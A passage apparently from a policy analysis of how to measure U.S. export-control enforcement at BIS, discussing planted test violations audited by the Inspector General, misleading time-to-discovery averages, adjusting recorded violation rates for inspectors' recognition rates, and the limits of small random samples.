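The Commerce Department's Inspector General could draw the samples and plant the violations, since it already audits BIS and does not depend on the results looking good.

Time to discovery is the easiest measure to misread because it leaves out undiscovered diversions. Suppose an agency has found five diversions, each after three months, and then finds a sixth that is 33 months old. Its average rises from three months to eight, even though finding the old diversion was useful. A manager whose bonus depended on the average would have a reason to leave old cases alone. It would be better to go back to each year's shipments later and report what share of the known diversions were discovered within six months.

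The recorded violation rate can also rise when inspections improve. Suppose the true rate among listed buyers falls from 20% to 15% while training and better equipment double the recognition rate from 30% to 60%. The recorded rate then rises from 6% to 9%, which could be misread as a 50% increase in smuggling. Dividing each recorded rate by the recognition rate from that year's planted tests recovers the true rates, provided the planted violations are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

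Small samples also make it hard to detect changes from year to year. With 300 random visits a year, a rise in the recorded violation rate from 6% to 9% means 27 violations instead of 18, a difference that could easily be chance. BIS would need several years of results, or a much larger random sample, to tell whether buyers' behaviour had changed.
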